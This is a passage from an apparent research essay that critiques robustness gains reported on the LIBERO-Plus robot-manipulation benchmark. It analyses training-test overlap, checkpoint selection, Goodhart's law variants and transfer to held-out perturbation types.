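The reported average of 82.3% is probably a mistake. Weighting the family scores by the number of tasks gives 81.6%, which makes the gain 2.2 points. The same calculation reproduces the zero-shot average of 79.5% and the averages that Wei and colleagues report for π0 and π0.5.

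By this calculation, the camera family adds 4.1 points and the other six families together subtract 1.9. On tasks where the camera stays in place, Libra-VLA's success rate fell from 81.5% to 79.2%, so a developer with a fixed camera would have done better without the training.

The drop in the language score is odd, given all the reworded instructions in the training set. The policy may have learned from them to rely less on the words, which would hurt mainly on the Goal suite. Scores by suite would show whether the losses are concentrated there.

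Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on the data, and it reached 67.4%, up from the 53.6% that Fei and colleagues had measured zero-shot. Its camera score rose from 13.8% to 79.6%, which accounts for about three quarters of the gain, while its noise score fell from 79.0% to 68.3% even though the training set included noisy images. The before and after scores come from different groups, so part of the change may come from differences in setup. Still, the ordering of the gains across models makes sense, since π0 started with the lowest camera score and gained the most overall, while Libra-VLA started with the highest and gained the least.

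### A case where randomized training didn't help

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested π0 on LIBERO under 17 perturbations of its own. Eleven change the policy's inputs: six kinds of image damage (such as dead pixels or rotation), three kinds of altered instruction, extra objects, and varying light. The other six disturb the robot's actions through noise in its commands or an external force on the arm.

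The domain-randomization baseline was π0 fine-tuned with randomly chosen perturbations applied to its inputs. It averaged 61.8% over the 17 tests, slightly below the 62.6% of ordinary π0. Its score without any perturbation was also lower, at 94.8% compared with 96.0%.

This training could have included at most eleven of the 17 test perturbations, since the other six don't act on inputs. Guo and colleagues name external force as one perturbation their policies had not seen, but they don't list the ones the baseline trained on. Their procedure alters stored observations, so it may not have included extra objects, which normally require rendering the scene again. The table averages their results by group and includes RobustVLA, the method they propose.

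| Test perturbations | π0 (%) | Domain randomization (%) | RobustVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image damage (6) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| Extra objects and lighting (2) | 93.7 | 84.9 | 94.9 |
| Altered instructions (3) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 88.5 |
| Command noise and external force (6) | 43.2 | 42.3 | 51.2 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

Domain randomization helped with some kinds of image damage. With dead pixels, success rose from 20.8% to 54.5%. But when instructions contained distracting or ambiguous text, success fell from 79.2% to 56.7%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted to a few easy perturbations. That fits these results, but they didn't test it directly.

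RobustVLA chooses its perturbations less blindly. At training step $n$ it applies the perturbation $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

where $r_i$ is how much the perturbation has recently raised the policy's training loss, $n_i$ is how often the method has used it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Harmful perturbations come up more often, and rarely used ones get a bonus so that the method keeps checking them. RobustVLA also trains on the clean input at every step, and it adds worst-case noise to the actions in the demonstrations.

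A version without the action noise averaged 71.7%, 9.9 points higher than domain randomization. This is the closest comparison between the two methods, because both perturb only the inputs. So the way a developer mixes perturbed data into training can matter as much as having it. However, Guo and colleagues built the domain randomization baseline to compare with their own method and gave it the same settings, so someone who tuned it might get a higher score.

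None of the 17 perturbations moves the camera in the scene. The closest are image rotation, on which domain randomization gained 12.6 points, and image shifting, on which it lost 2.3. An average over these tests therefore leaves out camera changes, which accounted for most of the gain on LIBERO-Plus. When the camera tasks are excluded from LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT+ scores 6.8 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT_m and 4.9 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT.

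## What could explain a gain

A higher score after training on perturbed data may reflect real robustness or a close fit to the test conditions, but it may also reflect longer training, or developers choosing the checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) that happened to score best. Several of these can contribute to the same gain, and separating them requires extra training runs and fresh tests.

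### Five parts of a gain

Take the camera family as an example. Splitting up its gain requires four policies:

- the baseline, before any extra training
- the control, which is the baseline trained further on ordinary demonstrations
- the full policy, trained further on every perturbed family
- the no-camera policy, trained further on every perturbed family except camera viewpoint

The last three should train for the same number of steps on the same number of trajectories. Each policy then attempts newly drawn tasks at two sets of camera positions, one like the benchmark's and one far from anything in training. The reported gain is the sum

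$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{practice}} + \Delta_{\text{values}} + \Delta_{\text{family}} + \Delta_{\text{general}} + \Delta_{\text{selection}}$$

| Part | What produces it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | More training of any kind | The control's lead over the baseline at benchmark positions |
| Values | Test settings close to the trained ones | The full policy's lead over the control at benchmark positions, minus the same lead at distant positions |
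| Family | Learning to handle camera changes in general | The full policy's lead over the no-camera policy at distant positions |
| General | Learning something that helps even with an untrained kind of change | The no-camera policy's lead over the control at distant positions |
| Selection | Lucky checkpoints, or test tasks chosen by looking at the baseline's results | The reported gain, minus the gain on newly drawn tasks |

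Suppose the reported camera gain is 37 points and falls to 36 on new tasks, so selection contributed 1. The control beats the baseline by 2, which leaves 34 for the perturbed data. At distant positions the full policy leads the control by only 24, so 10 of the 34 points came from familiar values. If the no-camera policy leads the control by 4 there, the general part is 4 and the family part is 20. (These numbers are invented.)

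How much of a gain is credited to familiar perturbation values, and how much to the perturbation family, depends on how far the test values are from the trained range. A developer who tests just outside that range will credit nearly all of the gain to the family. If the test is so extreme that every policy fails, such as pointing the camera at the ceiling, the developer will wrongly conclude that the whole gain came from familiar values. Any part of the gain can also be negative.

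### What control runs have found

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) ran useful controls for the practice part on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up objects and put them in containers, then tested it on 50 stored layouts, where it succeeded in 42%. Twice as many ordinary demonstrations raised this to 48%, and adding random noise and missing inputs during training raised it to 44%. Their method, which adds distractors to the wrist camera's images, gives more detailed instructions and relabels pieces of failed attempts, reached 84%. With 50 layouts, the three lower scores are indistinguishable, so more of the same data evidently did little for this policy. The jump to 84% is too large to be explained by chance.

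They also measured two specific failures. An object held near the wrist camera drew the ordinary policy away from its target in 68% of trials, and when the policy closed its gripper on nothing, it lifted anyway 82% of the time. Training with distractors in the wrist view cut the first failure to 36% but left the second at 80%. Adding only the relabelled pieces left the first at 64% and cut the second to 44%. Each kind of data mostly repaired the failure it was aimed at, as one would expect if the general part of the gain is small.

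Training on one kind of perturbation can also improve robustness to another. Guo and colleagues found that a version of their method trained only on perturbed inputs performed better under two disturbances of the robot's actions.

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish overfitting to the exact test scenes from overfitting to the narrow range those scenes come from. When they drew new LIBERO starting scenes from the same generator and ran 10,000 rollouts per policy, the success rates of three policies changed by less than a percentage point. They also tested CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks. Its test always starts the blocks in the same poses, although they vary during training. Moving the blocks to other poses within the training range cut one policy's average from 4.17 completed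 tasks to 3.14.

So a developer who checks only that no test scene appears in the training set rules out just the smaller problem, at least on these benchmarks. But the policies had not trained on perturbed data, so the results don't measure how large the values part is on LIBERO-Plus.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) has better controls than most work on camera changes. It compares policies fine-tuned from π0.5 for 10,000 steps each: one on ordinary LIBERO, one on the public LIBERO-Plus camera data, and one on the study's own images with its proposed training loss switched off. The first is the practice control that Fei and colleagues lack. The last shows how much the loss adds beyond the new images. But the training cameras come from the same three sub-types as the test cameras, and no run leaves the family out.

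### Test tasks chosen by the old policies' failures

Fei and colleagues dropped tasks that most existing policies had solved. This left harder tasks and probably also kept some that those policies had failed through bad luck. Comparing scores on the 14,000 candidate tasks with scores on the final 10,030 gives a rough estimate of the two effects combined.

| Family | OpenVLA-OFT_m, candidates (%) | OpenVLA-OFT_m, final tasks (%) | Change | Change for OpenVLA-OFT |
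|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 57.9 | 55.6 | −2.3 | −3.3 |
| Robot starting state | 30.6 | 21.7 | −8.9 | −5.3 |
| Language | 83.6 | 81.0 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Lighting | 91.6 | 92.7 | +1.1 | +2.9 |
| Background texture | 83.6 | 91.0 | +7.4 | +0.9 |
| Sensor noise | 76.3 | 78.6 | +2.3 | −0.9 |
| Object layout | 73.2 | 68.7 | −4.5 | −2.9 |
| All | 71.0 | 67.9 | −3.1 | −3.3 |

About half of OpenVLA-OFT_m's 3.1-point drop comes from the final benchmark having fewer lighting and background tasks, which are easy. Across all ten policies, the change in total score ranges from a 3.9-point drop to a 0.7-point rise.

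Removing tasks that nearly every policy solved should not have raised a strong policy's background score by 7.4 points. Balancing the sub-types probably also removed many hard tasks, since OpenVLA-OFT_m had solved only about 79% of the 3,970 discarded tasks.

This limits how much of the measured 11.6-point gain the filter could have created. If OpenVLA-OFT+ solved the discarded tasks no more often than OpenVLA-OFT_m did, its gain over all 14,000 candidates would be

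$$11.6 \times \frac{10{,}030}{14{,}000} \approx 8.3$$

Selecting the tasks therefore probably added three points at most.

The starting-pose result is more doubtful as evidence of general robustness. The 8.6-point gain is in a family the model wasn't trained on, but selection had just lowered the baseline there by 8.9 points. If much of that drop was bad luck, much of the gain would disappear if OpenVLA-OFT_m were rerun on the same 1,550 tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that rollouts don't repeat exactly, so a rerun would be informative, and it would take very little compute compared with training.

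The benchmark's difficulty levels have a similar flaw. Fei and colleagues graded each task by how many of four policies solved it, and Level 5 holds the tasks that none solved. Those four policies score zero on Level 5 by definition, so a fifth policy of the same quality will appear to beat them there.

### The best of many checkpoints

In *MemoryVLA*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA with a memory of earlier moments. For SimplerEnv-Bridge, a simulated benchmark with four tasks, they trained for 50,000 steps, validated every 2,500, and reported results from the best of the 20 checkpoints. Qu, Gao and colleagues (2026) followed the same schedule for a similar design in *LaMem-VLA*. On LIBERO, both groups validated every 1,000 steps. Neither paper's main text names validation tasks separate from the reported ones, so both groups most likely chose checkpoints on the tasks they reported,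 though they may have used separate rollouts.

Reporting the best of 20 checkpoints could inflate scores on SimplerEnv-Bridge a lot. Each of the four tasks gets 24 rollouts, 96 in total, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4 points. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 7 points, above the true success rate. The real bias is probably smaller, because early checkpoints are worse and all checkpoints face similar scenes.

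Shi and colleagues report that MemoryVLA beat CogACT, an earlier VLA for which they used one released checkpoint, by 14.6 points. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead, though the comparison gave MemoryVLA an advantage. LaMem-VLA's lead over MemoryVLA, 73.9% against 71.9%, is much weaker evidence because it amounts to two more successes, 71 against 69.

The developers' other choices add to the problem. Shi and colleagues compared memory lengths of 4, 16 and 64 on SimplerEnv-Bridge. A length of 16 won by four rollouts, and they used it for their headline score. Jiang and colleagues openly report the best of several checkpoints for a small policy of their own, all evaluated on the reported suite.

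Picking a lucky checkpoint can't explain the gain Fei and colleagues report on LIBERO-Plus. With 10,030 rollouts, picking the luckiest of 20 equally good checkpoints would add less than a point to the total score. They also describe a single run of fixed length, with no choice among checkpoints.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can weaken its connection to a goal. Here the measure is the benchmark score, and the goal is a robot that still works under the changes it will encounter in use. Success rate was an imperfect measure even before any optimisation. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that perturbations can alter how VLAs behave even in rollouts that succeed.

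In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks favourable noise. This happens when a paper reports the best of 20 checkpoints. The practice is documented, but nobody has checked the 7-point inflation calculated above. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh rollouts would remove the bias.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Among policies that use their instructions, handling more rewordings probably indicates better language understanding. But a policy that doesn't use its instructions will also handle rewording, as Fei and colleagues documented for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite. Training on reworded instructions might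 make a policy depend even less on them, but nobody has shown this.

The PerturBot team designed a score that such a policy can't win. Liu and colleagues make some edits to the input that should leave the action alone and others that should change it by a known amount. If $R$ is how much the policy reacts to the first kind and $S$ is the fraction of the required change it makes for the second, both limited to between 0 and 1, the score is

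$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores the input has $R = 0$, which is perfect, but also $S = 0$, so it scores zero.

Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on the system. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two school tests whose scores are correlated, and a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. The pupils may do better on both tests, but one score now predicts the other less well. Similarly, training with moved cameras could improve a robot's performance in kitchens but make its LIBERO-Plus score a less accurate predictor of that performance.

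Jiang and colleagues documented an extreme case on SimplerEnv. Policies tested there normally learn from recordings of real robots, so a high score in simulation looks like generalisation. They instead recorded 120 scripted demonstrations in the simulator, close to the official test conditions, and trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts, one fewer than X-VLA, a broadly pretrained model about 40 times as large as each of them. The LIBERO-Plus gain may have a similar cause.

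*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments. On a robot benchmark, fresh rollouts can distinguish the two, because a checkpoint that scored well by luck loses its advantage on a new sample of moved camera positions, while a policy fitted to moved cameras keeps it.

Adversarial Goodhart requires somebody whose goals differ from those of the people relying on the measure. For example, a company that wants a contract could build its training scenes from the benchmark's public task files, knowing the buyer will look at the score. Nothing about OpenVLA-OFT+ suggests that this happened. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for a model that manipulates the measure of its own performance. A policy trained by imitation never observes its benchmark score,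 so on a robot benchmark people are more likely than the policy to manipulate the score.

### The case for training on expected changes

Training under varied conditions is a standard way to make a policy robust, and it worked outside the simulator long before LIBERO-Plus existed. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects from a single camera image. They used only crude simulated images with randomized textures, lights, camera positions and distractors. The network was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real photographs, and a real robot using its output picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter.

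Their ablations support training on the specific changes one expects. When the training images contained no distractors, the average error on real photographs with distractors rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, while the error on photographs of a lone object rose only from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm. The benefit also extended to kinds of distractors not seen in training. A detector trained with only geometric shapes as distractors still found a can of Spam among other groceries, and the robot picked it up in 9 of 10 trials.

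Tobin and colleagues also fitted the training to the place of use. They put the simulated camera roughly where the real one stood and varied its position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm. This is legitimate. If a warehouse knows that its cameras get knocked by up to ten degrees, it should train and test on such shifts, and for that warehouse the values part of the gain is as real as the family part. The practice part is also a real improvement in the robot, though the perturbed data did not cause it, whereas the selection part is of no use to anyone.

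The precedent offers little evidence about learning new movements, because the network only located objects and a conventional motion planner moved the arm. Tobin and colleagues also reported the best network from a small search over training settings, so their figures may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. The error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so a test in the simulator would have overstated the network's real-world accuracy about threefold. LIBERO-Plus scores could also overstate real-world performance, because the benchmark trains and tests in one simulator.

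A developer who defends a gain this way therefore needs to show that the robot's future conditions resemble the trained ones, and that the gain persists in a control run and on a fresh set of tasks. A sceptic needs to show that the gain shrinks at distant values or under other kinds of change, and that the robot will encounter these conditions. Pointing out that training and test share the same families isn't enough, since the warehouse shares them too.

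### Which variations were unseen?

Fei and colleagues conclude that their data makes a policy more robust to "a wide range of unseen environmental variations." Their results support this for new values within the families of perturbations used in training. The test uses textures, wordings and camera positions that are absent from the training set, although the camera angles differ by only 5 degrees. It includes no values far from the trained ones, so the part of the gain that holds across a whole family could be much smaller than the measured gain.

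There is little evidence of a gain on new families of perturbations. The only direct evidence is the doubtful gain on starting poses. The layout score is not direct evidence because it combines moved targets with distractors, and the policy trained on distractors.

The total score also cannot show what caused a gain. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a VLA called ABot-M0 solved 8,027 of the 10,030 tasks, or 80.0%, after training on ordinary LIBERO alone. *StarVLA-α* (2026) tests its own VLA under the same restriction, so that the benchmark measures transfer rather than the ability to "fit a specific robustness-oriented training distribution." Scores obtained with and without training on perturbed data measure different things, and a leaderboard that ranks them together would mislead readers.

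"Unseen" could also mean several familiar changes at once, as when somebody bumps the camera on a dark afternoon. Nearly every robot in use will face this. If two perturbations acted independently, a policy's success rate under both would be

$$s_{ij} = \frac{s_i\, s_j}{s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is its rate with no perturbation and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are its rates under each one alone. With OpenVLA-OFT's rates for camera changes and noise, this predicts about 47%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on that policy before any perturbed training, and it consistently did worse than independence predicts.

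In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), fine-tuning π0.5 on the LIBERO-Plus data raised its mean score under combined perturbations by 10.9 points. *VLA-GAUGE*'s own training data, which has fewer successful trajectories, raised scores by 26.1 to 45.2 points across six dimensions. But its developers built that data to fix weaknesses they had found with their own test, so the larger gains need the same controls as the gain on LIBERO-Plus.

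## Checking how close the training perturbations are to the test

Anyone with the settings of the training and test scenes can compare them before running any rollouts. The comparison limits what one can conclude from a good score. According to the published descriptions of LIBERO-Plus, which are vague in places, most of the test is very close to the training set.

### Five degrees of separation

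If a developer trains a policy with the camera moved to the left by various angles, the test can be close to those training perturbations or far from them.

| Degree of separation | Example | What success can show |
|---|---|---|
| Same instance | The test repeats a training scene exactly | The policy can redo a scene it trained on |
| Same range, new samples | Training and test both draw random angles from 0° to 45° | It copes with the variation it trained on |
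| Between trained values | Training uses only 0°, 20° and 40°, and the test uses 10° and 30° | It can fill gaps |
| Beyond the trained range | Training stops at 45°, and the test uses 60° and 75° | What it learned extends further than its data |
| New family | Training never moves the camera | It copes with a change nobody trained it for |

Tests further from the training perturbations are not always harder. A faint red tint may be easier for a policy that has never trained on lighting changes than a 75° camera shift is for one trained on shifts up to 45°. Closeness is also harder to judge when perturbations are combined. If training moves the camera either sideways or backwards but never both, a test that does both can use familiar values in a combination the policy has not seen.

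*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varies the physics of six simple control problems to compare how policies perform inside and outside the range they were trained on. In one, the policy has to hold a pendulum upright. The pendulum's length is 1 in the fixed version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version. Its mass varies in the same way.

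The interpolation score is the success rate of a policy trained and tested on the random version, so it measures performance on new samples from the same range. The extrapolation score combines the success rates for three pairs of training and test versions: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme. Averaged over the six problems, PPO scored 78.2% when trained and tested on the fixed version, 70.6% on interpolation and 48.4% on extrapolation. On a simulated one-legged robot, the same three scores were 85.5%, 39.7% and 10.4%. Another algorithm still scored 93.6% on extrapolation when balancing a pole on a cart, so the drop in one problem is a poor guide to the drop in another.

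Part of the drop is by design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. For someone training on perturbed data, the relevant part of the extrapolation score is the one for policies trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one, since the other two parts come from policies trained without any variation.

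### Where each LIBERO-Plus family falls

The table compares the test settings with what Fei and colleagues report about the training set. They give no training ranges, so the last column is partly a guess.

| Perturbation | Test settings | How the training set differs | Likely degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Position shifted by 15° to 75°, distance up to doubled, direction turned by 2° to 10° | Angles differ by 5° | Between trained values |
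| Sensor noise | Four kinds of blur, and fog, at set strengths | Different parameters | Between trained values |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows on or off | Different parameters | Same range, new samples |
| Background texture | Textures from a collection of 950 | No shared textures | Same range, new samples |
| Language | Three styles of rewriting by a language model | Newly generated instructions | Same range, new samples |
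| Layout, distractors | Objects from 416 categories | No overlap in objects and poses | Same range, new samples |
| Layout, moved target | New position and orientation | No such data | New kind of change |
| Robot starting state | Joint angles shifted by 0.1 to 0.5 | No such data | New family |

If half of the layout tasks move the target, about 23% of the benchmark covers a kind of change missing from the training set, and the rest covers new settings of changes already in it.

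Fei and colleagues do not say whether the training strengths for noise lie inside the test range. The test applies Gaussian blur with a standard deviation from 1 to 10. Training at 5 would make some test images milder than the training images and others stronger, while training at 15 would make them all milder. They say only that the training parameters differ from those in their published table, which lists five strengths per kind of noise. One of their sample images is labelled severity 9, so the test may include strengths missing from the table, and the training strengths may match some of those.

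No numerical ranges for lighting are reported for either set. Shadows can only be on or off, so no shadow setting can be new by itself. Textures can't be ordered along a line, so it is hard to say whether a test texture lies between the training textures or beyond them. Two different brick walls count as separate textures, but training on one probably helps a lot with the other.

The distractors could be new objects or familiar objects in new places. If the policy has learned to ignore a can of soup on the left of the table, ignoring the same can on the right is much easier than ignoring an object it has never encountered.

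Fei and colleagues don't mention checking whether the reworded instructions in the training set overlap with those in the test. The training set has around 100 trajectories with reworded instructions per task, and the test has around 38 rewordings per task. I expect some near-duplicates, because there are a limited number of natural ways to ask for a bowl on a plate.

A text search across the two public sets would settle it.

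### Why a 5° gap tests interpolation

Suppose the test cameras are 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75° to the left of the original position, and each training camera is 5° short of one of them, at 10°, 25°, 40°, 55° and 70°. Four of the five test cameras are then between two training cameras, and the last is 5° outside the training range. If each training camera is instead 5° past a test camera, at 20°, 35°, 50°, 65° and 80°, all five test cameras fall inside the range, because the policy has already been trained on the view from 0°.

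A camera at distance $r$ from the scene that swings through an angle $\theta$ moves by

$$2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

At a distance of one metre, a 75° swing moves the camera 122 cm, but the nearest training camera is 9 cm from its new position. To test extrapolation, researchers could limit the training cameras to swings of up to 45° and keep the same test cameras. The test cameras at 60° and 75° would then be 26 cm and 52 cm from the nearest training camera.

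Even the 5° may overstate the gap. Fei and colleagues don't say whether each training camera is that far from every test camera or only from one. Their sample images show horizontal angles of 8°, 47° and 74° on one side and 40° and 61° on the other, which doesn't look like a regular grid. If a third of the 1,599 camera tasks move the camera around the scene, and the angles are spread evenly over 150°, there are three or four test cameras per degree. A training camera 5° from one of them would usually have the same horizontal angle as another, though perhaps at a different height or in a different task. Fei and colleagues mention no gap for the camera's distance.

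Policies seem to fill small gaps between viewpoints easily. *Efficient Camera Pose Augmentation for View Generalization in Robotic Policy Learning* (2026) added rendered viewpoints to 100 demonstrations. The first extra view brought the largest improvement, and going from three to four brought almost none. According to the paper, this is because the policy can interpolate once the views are dense enough.

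The phrase "viewpoint generalization" covers very different degrees of separation between training and test cameras. *Reading Geometric Anchors* (Tao and Huang, 2026) tests cameras up to 30° from the original, mostly in 5° steps, with 100 rollouts at each position. But its method assumes that the developer knows the new camera's position during training, and it trains on synthetic images from that position. The paper states this assumption openly, and it suits a robot with a fixed camera, but it means the test position counts as a trained value on the scale above.

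### Measuring closeness with image features

Comparing settings by name can miss similarities. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures with overlaid, shifted copies of themselves. The classifiers became better at recognising motion-blurred pictures without training on motion blur, because the overlaid copies look blurred.

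They measured this kind of similarity in four steps:

1. Train a classifier with only default augmentation, and use its last hidden layer to turn any image into a list of features.
2. Apply an image change $t$, such as a blur, to 100 fixed images and average how far the features move: $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)]$.
3. Average $f$ over 100 random draws of the test corruption $c$.
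4. Draw 100,000 changes $a$ from the training augmentations, and find the one closest to that average.

The result is the minimal sample distance:

$$d = \min_a \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

They used the closest training example because a few similar examples can be enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. The distance between the training and test averages grew steadily as the share of images with impulse noise fell, so it predicted the error badly.

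Mintun and colleagues then trained classifiers with 512 combinations of augmentations and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so classifiers trained on augmentations closer to the corruption generally made fewer mistakes. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs.

They also built a new test from the 10 corruptions, out of 30 candidates, that were least similar to those in ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted photographs. They matched its difficulty to ImageNet-C's for an ordinarily trained classifier. Two augmentation methods, AugMix and Patch Gaussian, had cut the error on ImageNet-C by almost the same amount, 8.9 and 8.8 points, but on the new corruptions AugMix cut it by 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian by only 1.1. Models that did not rely mainly on augmentation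 did not consistently do worse on the new test, so it was probably not just harder.

### What it would take for robot scenes

A simulator can render the same moment of a demonstration with and without a perturbation, which makes the first steps easy. A developer could take a policy from before the perturbed training, extract its image features for a hundred such moments, and find the training setting closest to each test setting. Treating the test settings separately is better, because averaging a camera on the left with one on the right could cancel out much of the change. LIBERO-Plus stores the test camera's parameters in the task filenames, so a short script can collect them.

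Checking whether the distance predicts success is harder. Mintun and colleagues could train hundreds of small classifiers, but training that many 7-billion-parameter VLAs would take far too much compute. A smaller policy and a few dozen training sets might be enough.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for LIBERO-Plus. The nearest equivalent comes from Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, who used a policy's own features to predict its failures on a real robot. They edited ordinary camera images to show, say, different lighting or a person beside the table. For each edited image $o$, they measured the distance to the closest ordinary images $o_i$, using a version of

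$$s(o) = \min_i \big(1 - \cos(\phi(o), \phi(o_i))\big)$$

where $\phi$ gives the policy's features. They flagged images above a threshold, chosen so that the share of ordinary images flagged matched the policy's ordinary failure rate. The share of edited images flagged was then the predicted failure rate.

Over 500 real trials in twelve conditions, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would lower success more than having a person stand nearby. A change of a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. This is good evidence that feature distance matters for robots too, but Majumdar and colleagues compared test conditions for a given policy, whereas Mintun and colleagues varied the training set.

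*Beyond End-Task Success* (2026) supports the same idea. It used the visual distance between two scenes to predict whether experience from one would work in the other. For image-based policies, a random successful pair was closer than a random failed pair in 85% to 96% of comparisons when appearance changed, and in 70% to 91% when the layout changed.

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against relying on feature distance. It found that for VLAs and similar models, the distances in successful and failed rollouts overlap too much to detect errors well. This is compatible with the finding above, because a measure can predict the average success rate at a camera position and still be poor at identifying which rollouts will fail there.

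Image distance is also the wrong measure for new starting poses, where the difficulty is in the movement. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) instead measures the gripper's position relative to the target object and calculates how far it is from the nearest such position in the training demonstrations. Moving the bowl 10 cm to the left and starting the gripper 10 cm to the right then count as the same change, so one scale covers both kinds of perturbation missing from the LIBERO-Plus training set. The measure ignores the gripper's orientation, so it would miss a twisted wrist if the gripper started in the right place.

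### Perturbations already in the pretraining data

A VLA has already trained on other data before fine-tuning. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar corruptions, because web image collections already contain plenty of blur, noise and fog. They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures, and compared both these and ImageNet-C with LAION, a huge web collection.

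They offer three kinds of evidence. Searching LAION by keyword easily turned up images like those in ImageNet-C. Modern models scored uniformly well on ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new distortions. The FID, which measures the distance between the overall feature distributions of two image sets, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and the new set. The keyword search is the most convincing, given what Mintun and colleagues found about rare examples. If one web image in a thousand is foggy, the FID will hardly change, but a model may still have trained on millions of foggy images.

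The LAION-C team also fine-tuned a classifier on over 336,000 images with the exact test distortions, which raised its average accuracy across the six distortions from 57% to 88%. They took this only as proof that the distorted images were still recognisable, whereas Fei and colleagues took a similar gain as evidence of robustness. The LAION-C team suspected that the classifier had learned to use spurious features, and they asked others not to train on the set except for analysis.

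OpenVLA's image encoders also come from large-scale pretraining, so they were probably trained on foggy and blurry images before any robot training. OpenVLA still succeeds in only 15.2% of the LIBERO-Plus noise tasks. Pretraining on such images evidently doesn't help much unless the policy can still connect them to the right actions. For camera viewpoints, the robot data used in pretraining probably matters more, because it was recorded from many camera positions.

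A developer who wants to call a perturbation family new should therefore check every stage of training, which is often impossible. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* had this problem with the policy LingBot-VLA, whose training data is undocumented. The developer can then still claim that the family was absent from the fine-tuning data, but not that the policy had never encountered it.

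## Testing on perturbation types left out of training

Fei and colleagues left new starting poses and moved targets out of their training set, so LIBERO-Plus incidentally tests whether training on some kinds of perturbation helps a policy with others. The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Several groups tested this more deliberately in 2026, and their results range from almost no transfer to about two thirds of the gain. The highest figures come from the experiments that are worst at separating robustness from general skill.

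### The accidental test in LIBERO-Plus

From new starting poses, OpenVLA-OFT+ succeeds in 30.3% of tasks, compared with 21.7% for OpenVLA-OFT_m and 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT. One way to judge a gain like this is to divide it by the gain on the changes the policy did train on, which gives a transfer ratio:

$$T = \frac{\text{gain on held-out perturbations}}{\text{gain on trained perturbations}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the policy improved as much on the held-out changes as on the trained ones, and a ratio of 0 means it did not improve on the held-out ones at all.

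The training set fully covers five of the LIBERO-Plus families: camera, language, lighting, background and noise. Weighted by number of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT+'s average score on these five is 12.9 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT_m's and 14.0 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT's. The transfer ratio to starting poses is therefore 0.67 (8.6/12.9) relative to OpenVLA-OFT_m and −0.11 (−1.6/14.0) relative to OpenVLA-OFT. The 0.67 figure is less trustworthy because the selection of test tasks had lowered OpenVLA-OFT_m's starting-pose score.

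OpenVLA-OFT+ ranks sixth on the starting-pose tasks among the eleven policies that Fei and colleagues list, behind some that are much weaker overall. For example, UniVLA, a VLA that learned part of its action representation from video, succeeds in 46.2% of the starting-pose tasks but only 42.9% of the whole benchmark.

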